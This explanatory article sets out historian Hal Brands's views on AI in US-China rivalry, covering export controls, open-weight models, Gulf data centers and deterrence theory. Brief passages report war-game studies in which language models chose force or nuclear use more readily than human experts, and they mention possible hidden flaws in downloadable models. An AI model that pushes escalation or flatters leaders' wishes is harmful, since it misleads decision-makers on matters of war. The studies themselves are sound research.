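# Hal Brands on AI and great-power rivalry

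## Who is Hal Brands, and why does he think AI matters to great-power rivalry?

Hal Brands is an American historian of US foreign policy who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) as an area of competition between the strongest states. He holds the Henry Kissinger chair in global affairs at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies and is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-of-center think tank in Washington. His work on AI consists of newspaper columns, an edited volume and interview remarks. It deals mostly with the United States and China: why a lead in AI matters, how Washington could lose it, how AI changes war, and whether either country can safely slow down.

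Brands has also worked in government. He was special assistant to the Secretary of Defense for strategic planning in 2015 and 2016, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Hal Brands* page, and then lead writer for a commission that reviewed the Pentagon's defense strategy. He now sits on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Mitch McConnell, as Senate Republican leader, appointed him to a term that ends on December 31, 2026. The biography on the USCC's *Hal Brands* page also lists an advisory post at the consultancy Macro Advisory Partners.

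Brands writes a weekly column for Bloomberg Opinion, according to the Wilson Center's *Hal Brands* page. Bloomberg publishes it first, and AEI then reposts it among its own fellows' commentary. The notes to *The Anti-Strategic President*, a July 2026 podcast from The Bulwark, link to AEI's site for his "latest in Bloomberg".

### Some terms

Great-power rivalry is long-term competition between the strongest states for military, economic and political influence. The AI race is the contest, mainly between the United States and China, to develop and use advanced AI first. The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of AI into an economy, government or military, as distinct from its invention. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. A first-mover advantage is a lasting benefit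 a country gains by reaching a technology before its rivals.

Governments try to hold a rival back with export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. They have far less control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Deterrence, a Cold War staple, means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or that the losses would outweigh the gains. Strategic stability means that no power sees an advantage in striking first or escalating. In reciprocal restraint, each rival slows down on condition that the other does too.

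### Eurasia and the dangerous decade

Brands came to AI with a settled view of world politics. In *Allies, Autocrats, and AI*, an AEI podcast episode, Pethokoukis (2025) asked him about the familiar comparison between today's rivalry and older ones in which a rising power challenged an established one, such as Athens and Sparta. Brands saw merit in the comparison but prefers a geographical version, the subject of his book *The Eurasian Century* (2025). He argues that since the beginning of the nineteenth century, large, aggressive states inside Eurasia have repeatedly tried to conquer big parts of the supercontinent and use them as a base for projecting power around the world. His examples are France under Napoleon, Germany in both world wars, and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He sees a version of the same pattern in China, particularly when he counts it together with Russia, Iran and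 North Korea.

On this view, the winner gets to write the world's rules. The United States used its position to promote freedom of navigation, a fairly open world economy and conditions in which democracies could do well. Brands expects an order under China and its partners to revolve around the Chinese economy, be hostile to democracy and human rights as Americans understand them, and bring more seizures of territory like those in Ukraine and the South China Sea.

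The pattern fits some cases better than others. Napoleon and Hitler overran most of Europe. The Soviet Union held the eastern half after 1945 but never invaded the western half. China has pressed its claims at sea and threatened Taiwan, but it has not set out to conquer a region. Applying the pattern to China is therefore a forecast, which readers can doubt even if they accept Brands's history.

*Danger Zone* (2022), which Brands wrote with the political scientist Michael Beckley, argues that the sharpest phase of the rivalry with China will last about a decade. Most people in Washington described the rivalry as a marathon. Brands and Beckley thought China was nearing its peak because its growth was slowing, its population was about to shrink, and its neighbors were banding together against it. A state that has risen fast and sees its opportunities shrinking may gamble while it still can,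 as they believe Germany did in 1914 and Japan in 1941.

The book came out a few months before ChatGPT. If, as it argues, the worst danger falls within the decade, even a short American lead in AI would be valuable because it would cover the most dangerous years. But AI could also undermine the book's thesis. If China used AI to raise output with fewer workers, it might not have peaked at all. It would then have less reason to gamble, and it would be a stronger rival for longer.

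### From technology to rules

Brands thinks AI matters to this rivalry because great-power "competitions are fundamentally technological contests," as he wrote in his August 12 column, *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (Brands, 2025). He argued that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set its rules. In a review of *Geopolitics of AI* (Brands, 2026), a volume Brands edited, Amer Alnajar of Kennesaw State University quotes a blunter version as the book's opening axiom: "Technological revolutions make geopolitical revolutions."

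Brands gave the fullest version of this argument to Pethokoukis in November 2025, when he said that the countries that set the rules are those that dominate the key technologies and also "the processes that are needed to turn those into broad-based economic gains." In this account, a country that leads in a technology must also spread it through its economy and armed forces to grow richer and stronger, and it then uses that strength to shape the international order. Brands makes the same point in the August column when he denies that the race has a single finish line. The full text appears in Asia Business Daily's *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*.

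### Do the precedents bear him out?

Brands cites Britain in the nineteenth century and America in the twentieth as evidence. Alnajar lists steam, steel and the atom as the technologies behind the volume's account, and computing belongs on that list for the later part of the American century.

Britain seems to fit the chain only partly. It industrialized first, its navy policed the sea lanes, and London financed much of the world's trade. But Britain won command of the sea with sailing ships, at Trafalgar in 1805, and industrial wealth later helped pay to keep it. Britain also kept its central role in the world economy after losing its technological lead. By 1900 the United States and Germany both made more steel than Britain, and German firms led the world in synthetic dyes, yet the gold standard still centered on London in 1914. The United States had the world's largest economy by then,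 but it didn't build an international order of its own until the 1940s, after two world wars had ruined most of its competitors.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and the rise of great powers, has tested this kind of claim more systematically. He told the podcast of ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he studied the first two industrial revolutions and the US–Japanese contest in information technology for lessons about AI. He said all three cases pointed to something very different from the standard account, in which the leading country monopolizes cutting-edge innovation in a fast-growing new industry. Ding argues that the countries that pulled ahead did so through diffusion, because they had enough ordinary engineers and mechanics to spread a broadly useful technology through many industries. This weakens the one-line version of Brands's premise, but the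 version Brands gave Pethokoukis holds up fairly well because it already includes diffusion, the step Ding thinks decisive.

A great power can also keep its technology and still lose its position. Britain had jet engines, radar and some of the first electronic computers after the Second World War, but it declined. In October 2026 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the historian Niall Ferguson and the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on AI and the fall of empires. According to 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, they describe a trilemma between technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare. A state can manage two of these, they argue, but will struggle to manage all three. Their example is postwar Britain, which retreated because of debt and welfare spending.

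Brands makes a weaker claim about nuclear weapons. He told Pethokoukis that the first country to build them gained "a significant military advantage," citing them to illustrate the idea of a finish line. But that advantage did little to make the Soviet Union comply with American wishes. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and in those four years Moscow installed communist governments across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The Soviet Union also refused the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Lasting rules came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the two superpowers drafted together long after the American monopoly had ended.

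The institutions of the American order got their start mainly from American industry and money, not the atomic bomb. Delegates agreed on the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1944 and signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, weeks before the first atomic test. The bomb helped later, by letting Washington promise to defend Western Europe and Japan without matching the size of the Soviet army. This precedent counts against the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will dictate terms.

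The history of computing supports Brands's premise better. The Soviet Union could not make or use computers on anything like the American scale, and by the early 1980s the chief of its general staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, was warning that Western electronics were transforming conventional war. American firms and agencies also shaped the internet's basic standards and institutions. Yet the United States already led the Western world when the digital era began, so its lead in computing may have prolonged its dominance but could not have produced it. Japanese companies, moreover, overtook American ones in memory chips in the 1980s, and Washington, on which Japan depended for its defense, pressed Tokyo into the semiconductor agreement of 1986. In that case the stronger political power set terms for the technological leader, the reverse of what Brands's premise would suggest.

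So a lead in technology seems to help a country that already has money, industry and allies, but not to replace them well. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in Brands's volume, warns that leading powers hoping to turn an AI advantage into geopolitical dominance face "formidable obstacles," including dependence on outside resources and the difficulty of adopting the technology. According to Alnajar, Brands writes in the concluding chapter that first movers are "eventually overtaken." Brands used the word "tends" in his August column, and the history supports a claim of about that strength.

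### What he says about AI and China

In the interview, Brands treated AI as one of several technologies, along with quantum computing, synthetic biology and advanced robotics, that could raise productivity in whichever country masters and spreads them. He stressed the word "could", saying in November 2025 that in many cases nobody had yet proven the value. The military uses he mentioned were for a war in the western Pacific, such as a better picture of the battlefield and swarms of small weapons in the Taiwan Strait.

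He also thinks several AI races are under way at once. One is to reach AGI, and another is to work out how to apply AI productively, at scale, in the economy and the defense industry. He thought the United States was doing well at the frontier, where American firms produced most of the best models, but he was much less sure about how it was doing in applying AI.

Brands said he was not competent to judge the technical claims about whether AGI is feasible, or to settle whether robots will kill everyone in ten years. He still wants the government to give AI, as a tool of national power, as much thought as it once gave nuclear weapons, even if the chance of a large benefit is modest. He would take the alarming scenarios seriously without letting them paralyze policy, since rivals will act regardless. In his view, many of those scenarios rest on a misunderstanding of international politics and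 a misreading of the Cold War. His examples were runaway escalation, crises and autonomous weapons. A historian of the Cold War has some standing on those subjects, but his reading of that period is of little help in judging whether people can keep control of a system more capable than they are.

His sharpest remarks were about chips. Brands credits President Trump with wanting America to be the AI superpower, but thinks Trump's fixation on the trade balance leads him to overvalue things like Chinese soybean purchases. Trump had recently backed away from the boldest proposals to loosen chip exports. But Brands said export controls had been frozen for most of the presidency and had been loosened for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. He called it "laughable" to suppose that selling China better chips would keep it dependent on American technology and stop it from developing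 its own, when fifteen years of Chinese industrial policy suggested otherwise. That record does show that China wants its own chips regardless of what the US sells. It doesn't show how much American sales would slow Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers, a point Nvidia's defenders would press.

Brands does not think the United States can win such a contest alone. He argues that China is so large that Washington has to pool supply chains, factories and arms production with its allies. He gives the example of drones. American industry builds sophisticated, expensive ones in small numbers, but recent wars have consumed thousands of cheap ones, which Ukraine knows more about making than the Pentagon does.

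### His writings on AI

Brands had written a column on AI as a subject in its own right by August 2025. It may not have been his first writing on AI, because in November he told Pethokoukis that he had done "a little bit of writing" on the doomsday scenarios, which the column does not discuss. The dates of the last three columns below are the ones AEI lists beside *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026), another of his pieces.

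- August 12, 2025: "How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China," Bloomberg column.
- November 11, 2025: "Allies, Autocrats, and AI," the interview with Pethokoukis.
- July 2026: *Geopolitics of AI*, eighteen chapters from Johns Hopkins University Press, with an introduction and conclusion by Brands.
- September 16, 2026: AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a column that ties any American slowdown to reciprocal Chinese restraint.
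- October 13, 2026: "AI Is Redrawing the Map of the US-China Rivalry," column.
- October 20, 2026: "The Pentagon Needs More Than Killer Drones," column.
- November 16, 2026: "How the US Can Survive the AI Danger Zone," a column whose title borrows from the 2022 book.

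## How could the United States lose the AI race, according to Brands?

Brands thinks the United States could build the world's best AI models and still lose the race to China. In an August 12, 2025, column, he gave three reasons: China may prove better at putting AI to use, the Trump administration has made a risky bet on data centers in the Persian Gulf, and it has loosened the export controls that were slowing Chinese companies. Brands called the American position "perilous" and blamed Trump in particular for "gutting policies that might hold Beijing back."

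### The two plans of July 2025

Brands was responding to two government plans. In July 2025 the White House published a 23-page plan to cut regulation, speed up the building of data centers and strengthen America's technological position abroad, partly through export controls. China answered three days later with a 13-point plan. In the full text that Asia Business Daily carried, Brands treats the Chinese plan mainly as diplomacy. Beijing had long made AI part of its industrial policy at home, and it now wanted to lead in writing the rules for how other countries develop and use AI.

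That contrast is slightly overstated, because the American plan also had a chapter on diplomacy, and in it the administration promised to encourage open-weight models and help businesses adopt AI faster. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, although the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China that same month. The administration had already identified most of the problems Brands raised, so he was largely objecting to what Trump was doing.

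China has kept up its diplomacy. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) opens with a Chinese vice minister making Beijing's case at a United Nations meeting that May. Mbachu (2026) writes in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* that other countries face a choice between Washington's market-driven approach and Beijing's open-source one, which is meant to be accessible and safe.

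### How big is the American lead?

Brands cited American officials who estimated the US lead at up to two years, but he said Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were closing the gap quickly.

Two years was at the top of the range of estimates for the American lead. In June 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. A year later, Ryan Hass, host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), played a clip in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Chinese as "trailing substantially." In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the strongest American models on public release, and the leading American labs have stronger models that they have not released. The United States is ahead, but its lead looks much shorter than two years.

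The value of a lead in AI depends on how fast models improve. A six-month lead matters little if models barely change in that time, but if they improve a great deal, the leader may have abilities, in hacking for example, that the follower cannot yet defend against.

The American advantage is clearer in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group tracked, and China had about 15%. Chips are also the part of the lead that Washington can protect by law, which helps explain why Brands emphasizes them so much.

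### China's strength in using AI

Brands is more worried about diffusion. He cited a *Foreign Affairs* article by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, who wrote that China had begun to bring robots and extreme automation into its factories on a large scale. China already manufactures more than any other country, and AI could help it build ships, missiles and drones more cheaply. China could then gain more power from slightly worse models than the United States gains from the best ones. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a post from July 2025, similarly warns that America could reach the frontier first and still lose the larger contest.

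Robot installations seem to support Brands's argument. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories in China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no advanced AI. The figures show that China automates quickly, which should help it adopt AI later.

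Across the whole industry, the lead is more divided. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), which grades the competition layer by layer, rates China dominant in connected devices and the "G7+" (the G7 countries and their partners) dominant in digital applications and services. The G7+ lead in putting AI into software may do more for American growth, since services make up most of the American economy, but China's lead in putting it into machines would matter more in a long war.

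Jeffrey Ding, whose work on earlier industrial revolutions supports Brands's emphasis on diffusion, doubts that China is good at it. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, and that people who look only at its leading companies overrate China. Brands's evidence comes from advanced factories, and he doesn't discuss ordinary smaller firms, which are the real test of diffusion as Ding defines it.

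Brands also counts Beijing's power over its companies as an advantage. The Chinese government can use private inventions for its own purposes, including controlling its population, more easily than Washington can. But officials can push companies into bad decisions. In the week the column appeared, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated failures, DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia's.

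### Models anyone can download

Chinese companies do especially well in open-weight models, and Brands thinks this could win them users even if they never build the most advanced models. A startup can adapt an open-weight model to its own product without paying the developer for each use. Engineers then build tools around the model and learn its quirks, which makes switching harder. Brands connects this to China's "Digital Silk Road," a program that spreads Chinese technology and technical standards to developing countries.

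Brands was writing mostly about competition for foreign markets, but companies in the United States have also taken up Chinese models. In November 2026 *The Record* covered a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work.

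Brands's prediction about adoption has held up well, but it's less clear how much power adoption gives China. An American company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does not have to send its data to China and may pay the developer nothing, and Beijing cannot switch the model off. China still gains because its developers attract talent and set technical habits, while American labs lose some of the revenue that pays for their next models. The models may also contain hidden flaws, which are hard to find among billions of parameters.

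The advantage may not last. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China to stop making its most powerful models freely downloadable. Companies could keep the versions they already had, but those would quickly become outdated. China would then have to sell its best models much as American labs do, and foreign customers would have to trust a Chinese supplier with their data.

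### The bet on the Gulf

In spring 2025 Trump signed agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to build large data centers there with American chips. The Gulf states have cheap energy and a lot of money to invest, and AI companies need both. Brands thought the deals could greatly benefit the United States by tying both countries to American technology. He also thought they could go badly wrong if China gained access to the chips or Iran attacked the data centers.

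Chinese companies can gain access to chips sold to a third country by buying them from smugglers or by renting computing time in a data center there. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but knowing who uses them and for what takes much closer monitoring. When the Commerce Department approved large sales to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements.

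An Iranian attack was the more visible danger. A data center is a large building in a known place that needs constant power and cooling, so someone with cheap drones can disable it without destroying many chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target such sites to harm a rival.

Brands named Iranian missiles and drones as a threat in August 2025. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Within days, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centers in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Olson (2026), a fellow Bloomberg columnist, wrote in March that AI's infrastructure looked more fragile the longer the war went on.

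Brands was right about the danger, but the damage to the American position was limited, because these were ordinary cloud facilities and most American computing power is in the United States. The war matters more for plans to expand in the Gulf. Investors and insurers now have to price in the risk of air attacks, and Gulf governments have to find air defenses for data centers as well as for oil terminals and airports.

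### Selling chips to China

Brands considered the chip policy an even bigger problem. The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia's H20 chip fell just below the limits. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue.

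Brands objected that the government, which decides whether a sale is safe, now earns money when it says yes. He also blamed Trump's wish for a trade deal for the freeze on new controls. Yet the controls were working, as Chinese companies admitted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the chip ban was. Brands cited a former White House official, Ben Buchanan, who warned that Trump was giving China the chips it needed to improve at cyberwarfare and drone attacks.

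Nvidia's H20 shows why chip sales to China are hard to regulate. It is much slower than Nvidia's best chips at raw calculation, which matters most for training a model, but its fast memory makes it good at running a model after training. A country that wants to put AI into every factory and government office needs many such chips, so H20 sales would help China where Brands already considers it strong.

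Trump's aides replied that the sales would extend American influence and market share. They argue that engineers who use Nvidia's chips also learn its software and come to depend on it because switching is difficult. If Nvidia quits the Chinese market, Huawei gets its customers and can use the revenue to develop better chips and eventually sell them abroad. In August, Brands said only that the policy might erode America's lead in innovation. By November, he was calling the dependence argument laughable.

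Beijing's behavior has since weakened both sides' arguments. In the late summer of 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and that October Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. China does not depend on chips it turns away, and those chips do not help its military either.

Washington nevertheless went further. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing speed, with the government taking 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to judge such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nonzero's *The China Chip Rorschach Test* credits Sacks with helping to push the new policy through. Nvidia still could not sell China its most advanced chips.

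In *The New Cold War of Rocks vs. Chips*, Feffer describes a summit in China at which Trump approved sales of sophisticated chips, though not the best ones. China agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion of farm goods a year through 2028. This closely resembles the trade Brands had warned about, in which Washington gives up a strategic advantage for export orders.

Feffer also discusses China's control of most of the world's supply of rare earths, which Brands left out of the August column. American manufacturers need these metals for high-tech goods and weapons, and Trump came home without long-term access to them. Beijing had already restricted rare-earth exports in the spring of 2025, and American officials linked the return of the H20 to talks about easing those restrictions. Chinese pressure may therefore explain some of the loosening that Brands attributes to Trump's love of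 trade deals. A president who shared all of Brands's views would have faced the same pressure and needed other sources of rare earths before tightening the controls much.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, takes a middle position between Brands's critics and a general ban. He wants the United States to export its computing power everywhere except China. The argument about influence is stronger for those other countries, because India or Brazil might well settle on American technology if it is available and affordable, while China has been trying for years to replace it.

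### A new map

AEI lists a column by Brands titled "AI Is Redrawing the Map of the US-China Rivalry" under October 13, 2026. The title suggests that AI changes which places matter, an idea already present in his August 2025 warning about the Gulf. The Gulf mattered to Washington for its oil, and now it also matters for the electricity and money that go into data centers.

Other places matter in the AI race because AI depends on a few suppliers. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them, and South Korean firms lead in the fast memory that AI chips need. AEI's *The Chip War's Next Battleground* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as focused on AI supply chains "like never before." Nearly all these places lie along the edge of Eurasia, where Brands thinks the great contests of the past century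 were decided. AI would give him another reason to defend allies he already wanted to defend.

### Is it a race?

Officials like to call the contest a race. In another of the clips Hass played, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States could not lose "the AI arms race." Critics think the word "race" is misleading. Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs calls the contest "the race that isn't one" in the subtitle of his July 2026 paper, *The Great AI Game*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, asks which abilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, to count as ahead. He also asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics count as well.

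The United States and China may not be aiming at the same thing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to limits on their industry and to what Beijing wants from AI. A company trying to make cheap models for factories isn't really behind one trying to build AGI.

Brands's attention to diffusion addresses much of this criticism. He defined the race as a competition "to reach and exploit breakthroughs," and exploiting them has no obvious end. He also takes manufacturing and foreign markets seriously, so Bauschard's complaint about neglected factors applies less to him than to people who look only at the best models.

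Brands never explains how anyone would know that the United States had lost. He variously cites months of lead, market share, factory robots and access to chips, and a country could be ahead on two of these and behind on the others. Winning and losing are also poor terms for the spread of AI through an economy. If Chinese hospitals use AI to find more cancers, Americans lose nothing and may gain from the research, whereas cheaper Chinese drones could change the military balance. Brands would need to separate military gains like these from uses of AI that merely make China better off, although he could fairly reply that wealth eventually pays for weapons.

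An opposite objection is that the race may have a finish line. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier labs expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow, though other researchers are more skeptical. If the lab leaders are right, AI that surpasses people in every field could arrive within three to five years and transform geopolitics, and a short lead at the frontier could matter more than decades of diffusion. The importance of diffusion therefore depends partly on whether AGI is feasible, a question Brands leaves to others.

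## What does Brands think AI does to war and deterrence?

Brands expects peace between the great powers to depend on American superiority in AI. In *Geopolitics of AI*, which he edited, he writes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage." He also warns that ideas of stability left over from the Cold War "conceal strategic traps." Alnajar, who quotes both lines, considers the book the most serious single volume yet on AI's strategic stakes, but he finds that its contributors often complicate Brands's thesis.

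### Why Cold War ideas might mislead

By the 1970s many American strategists believed that the superpowers were safest when both were vulnerable. If each could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, neither could gain by striking first. Superiority looked dangerous because if one side came close to being able to disarm the other, the weaker side might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. The treaties of 1972 therefore capped long-range missiles and tightly limited defenses against them.

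These ideas are hard to apply to AI. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show what a model can do, and a spy can carry a copy of a model on a few drives. Extra warheads eventually added little to a nuclear arsenal, but AI has no obvious point at which further improvement stops mattering. A government that settled for parity might discover too late that its rival had pulled ahead. Brands probably has this kind of risk in mind, which would help explain why he prefers a clear lead.

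Brands could add that an American lead in AI is safer than a Chinese one. The United States is mostly content with the present order and has little to gain from a great-power war, while China wants Taiwan. The war on Iran made it harder to persuade foreigners of that argument.

American advantage can keep the peace only if the United States can hold its lead, that lead deters its rivals, and the rivals do not attack to end it.

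### Can the United States hold its lead?

Mark Leonard, who directs the European Council on Foreign Relations, disputes this in the book's next-to-last chapter. He writes that "AI will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage." If AI becomes a commodity like wheat or crude oil, which buyers can get from many sellers at much the same quality, no country can stay ahead by having the best models. Leonard thinks the deeper contest is about which idea of the human being countries build into their digital systems. According to Alnajar, Brands treats the chapter in his introduction only as a scenario in which alliances break up, and does not address the argument about commodities.

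One way it could happen is through copying. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries don't have to break into the Pentagon's systems, because those systems rely on frontier models that companies have released to the public. A rival can ask such a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique engineers call distillation.

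Distillation helps a follower stay close but is a poor way to get ahead. Outsiders cannot query models that American labs have not released, and running any good model at scale takes many chips, which export controls can restrict. Models a few months behind the frontier could therefore become a commodity while the most advanced ones remained American. The value of that lead would depend on the task. An older model can translate intercepted messages well, but finding an unknown flaw in an enemy's network may require the newest one.

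Alnajar argues that Brands is inconsistent because he expects rivals who move first to be overtaken eventually but does not apply the same reasoning to his claim about American advantage. Alnajar writes that "if the lead cannot be held, the bedrock dissolves."

A temporary lead could still last through the dangerous decade that Brands and Beckley describe, but Washington would need some other basis for peace afterward. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the chapter that warned of obstacles to AI dominance, suggests a possible one in recommending that countries build their own capacity while also managing their dependence on others through cooperative arrangements.

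### Does a lead deter rivals?

An American lead in AI could deter China by making an attack on Taiwan look hopeless. Chinese planners who expected American drone swarms to sink their fleet would have good reason not to attack.

Rivals would have to know about the advantage to be deterred by it, though a secret one may still win a war. The United States showed the world what an atomic bomb could do, but it can't demonstrate a cyberweapon without helping the target repair the flaw that the weapon exploits. If Washington claims an advantage without demonstrating it, Beijing may decide that it is bluffing.

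*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. It examines how AI could strengthen or threaten three functions of a state: deterring enemies and projecting force, building up national resources, and understanding a changing situation. The third is important to deterrence, which works only if both governments read the situation correctly.

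Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organize with American and Chinese participants. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation can't show how often this would happen in a real crisis, but it does show that a government can't count on a rival to take its military moves as reassurance. An American lead in AI would give China more reason for suspicion, since China could not see what the Americans had.

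Whether an American lead deters China depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and *Geopolitics of AI* is weak on this. Alnajar notes that it has no Chinese authors and none from India or elsewhere in the Global South.

Nuclear weapons also limit what a country can do with a lead in AI. A country that is far behind can still threaten retaliation if some of its nuclear forces survive, and missile submarines are good at surviving because they are hard to find. Some strategists worry that AI will find them by sifting faint signals from huge amounts of sensor data. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that, for now, the laws of physics still make submarines hard to detect. An American lead is therefore less frightening to China, and less useful to Washington, than it might otherwise be.

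Brands's own recent writing suggests that a lead in AI doesn't deter smaller conflicts. In his November 2026 column about the Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen, which AEI republished, he described an era of unrelenting competition in which "vicious great-power proxy wars are the norm," and pointed to Ukraine, the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea. The United States led in AI throughout that period. His claim about stability may cover only direct war between the great powers. No such war has happened, but nuclear weapons could explain that just as well.

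### Would a rival attack to stop it?

Brands's earlier work gives a reason to think an American AI lead could provoke China rather than deter it. Japan, one of the examples in *Danger Zone*, gambled on war in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. A growing lead, protected by a ban on chips, could put China in a similar position. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that as Washington tightens its controls, "a cornered China will hunt for leverage," possibly in the Taiwan Strait. It is hard to see how Brands can hold both views without explaining why the AI lead would frighten China into caution when the oil embargo pushed Japan into war.

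Nuclear weapons provide one explanation. States have attacked weapons programs mainly when the target could not hit back hard. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear program and decided against it. China would take a far greater risk by bombing data centers in Virginia.

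The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider gives Brands more support in her chapter on escalation, which Alnajar considers one of the strongest in the book. Drawing on experiments and war games, including her own, she concludes that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence." Preemption means attacking because an enemy seems about to attack.

Her 2023 paper with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, is one of the larger studies of this kind. They ran a war game in which 580 players worked in teams as the leaders of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether it learned of a weakness in its own. Teams that knew about their own weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons before they lost them, but they were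 more willing to automate nuclear launches or let lower-ranking commanders order them. The more serious danger came from teams that had the cyberweapon, because confidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

These game results partly support Brands, since a frightened China may be less likely to strike first than Cold War theory predicts. But the side with the advantage is more likely to overreach, which weakens his case because he wants that side to be the United States. Players in a game also know that nobody will die, so the results are better evidence about which pressures matter than about how often real leaders would give in to them.

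Language models behave differently from people in these games. In *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth, Schneider and others, 214 national security experts and language models played through the same fictional US–China crisis. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. They barely changed their choices when the researchers told them the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths."

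A later study from King's College London found a more alarming rate, with language models resorting to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated crises, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The article treats fear of an AI launching missiles as a distraction from more realistic threats. That seems right as long as governments keep models away from the launch decision. But a model that tends to recommend force could still do harm as an adviser, particularly if it gives overconfident leaders the advice they want to hear.

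### Sabotage or restraint

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a very different basis for stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain overwhelming AI superiority, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by attacking data centers. Knowing this, each country would hold back. The three think the leading AI powers are already roughly in this position.

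Their theory depends on rivals sabotaging a country that bids for too large a lead. Brands thinks a large American lead keeps the peace, which requires rivals not to make such attacks.

The proposal also has problems. A government must notice a dangerous project in time and judge how close it is to success, and noticing it is difficult when progress comes from better algorithms inside an ordinary-looking data center. Leaders would have to attack first on uncertain intelligence, rather than threaten to retaliate for an unmistakable attack as they did under mutual assured destruction. A country that expected sabotage could also spread its computing over many sites or hide it.

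Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, favors mutual restraint and resilience. He wants each country to give up some of the moves that would most threaten the other, and to strengthen its own networks, infrastructure and armed forces so that falling behind in AI would not be a disaster. A country can start building resilience on its own, and a country that feels secure has less reason to attack. Restraint is much harder because neither government can easily check what the other is doing.

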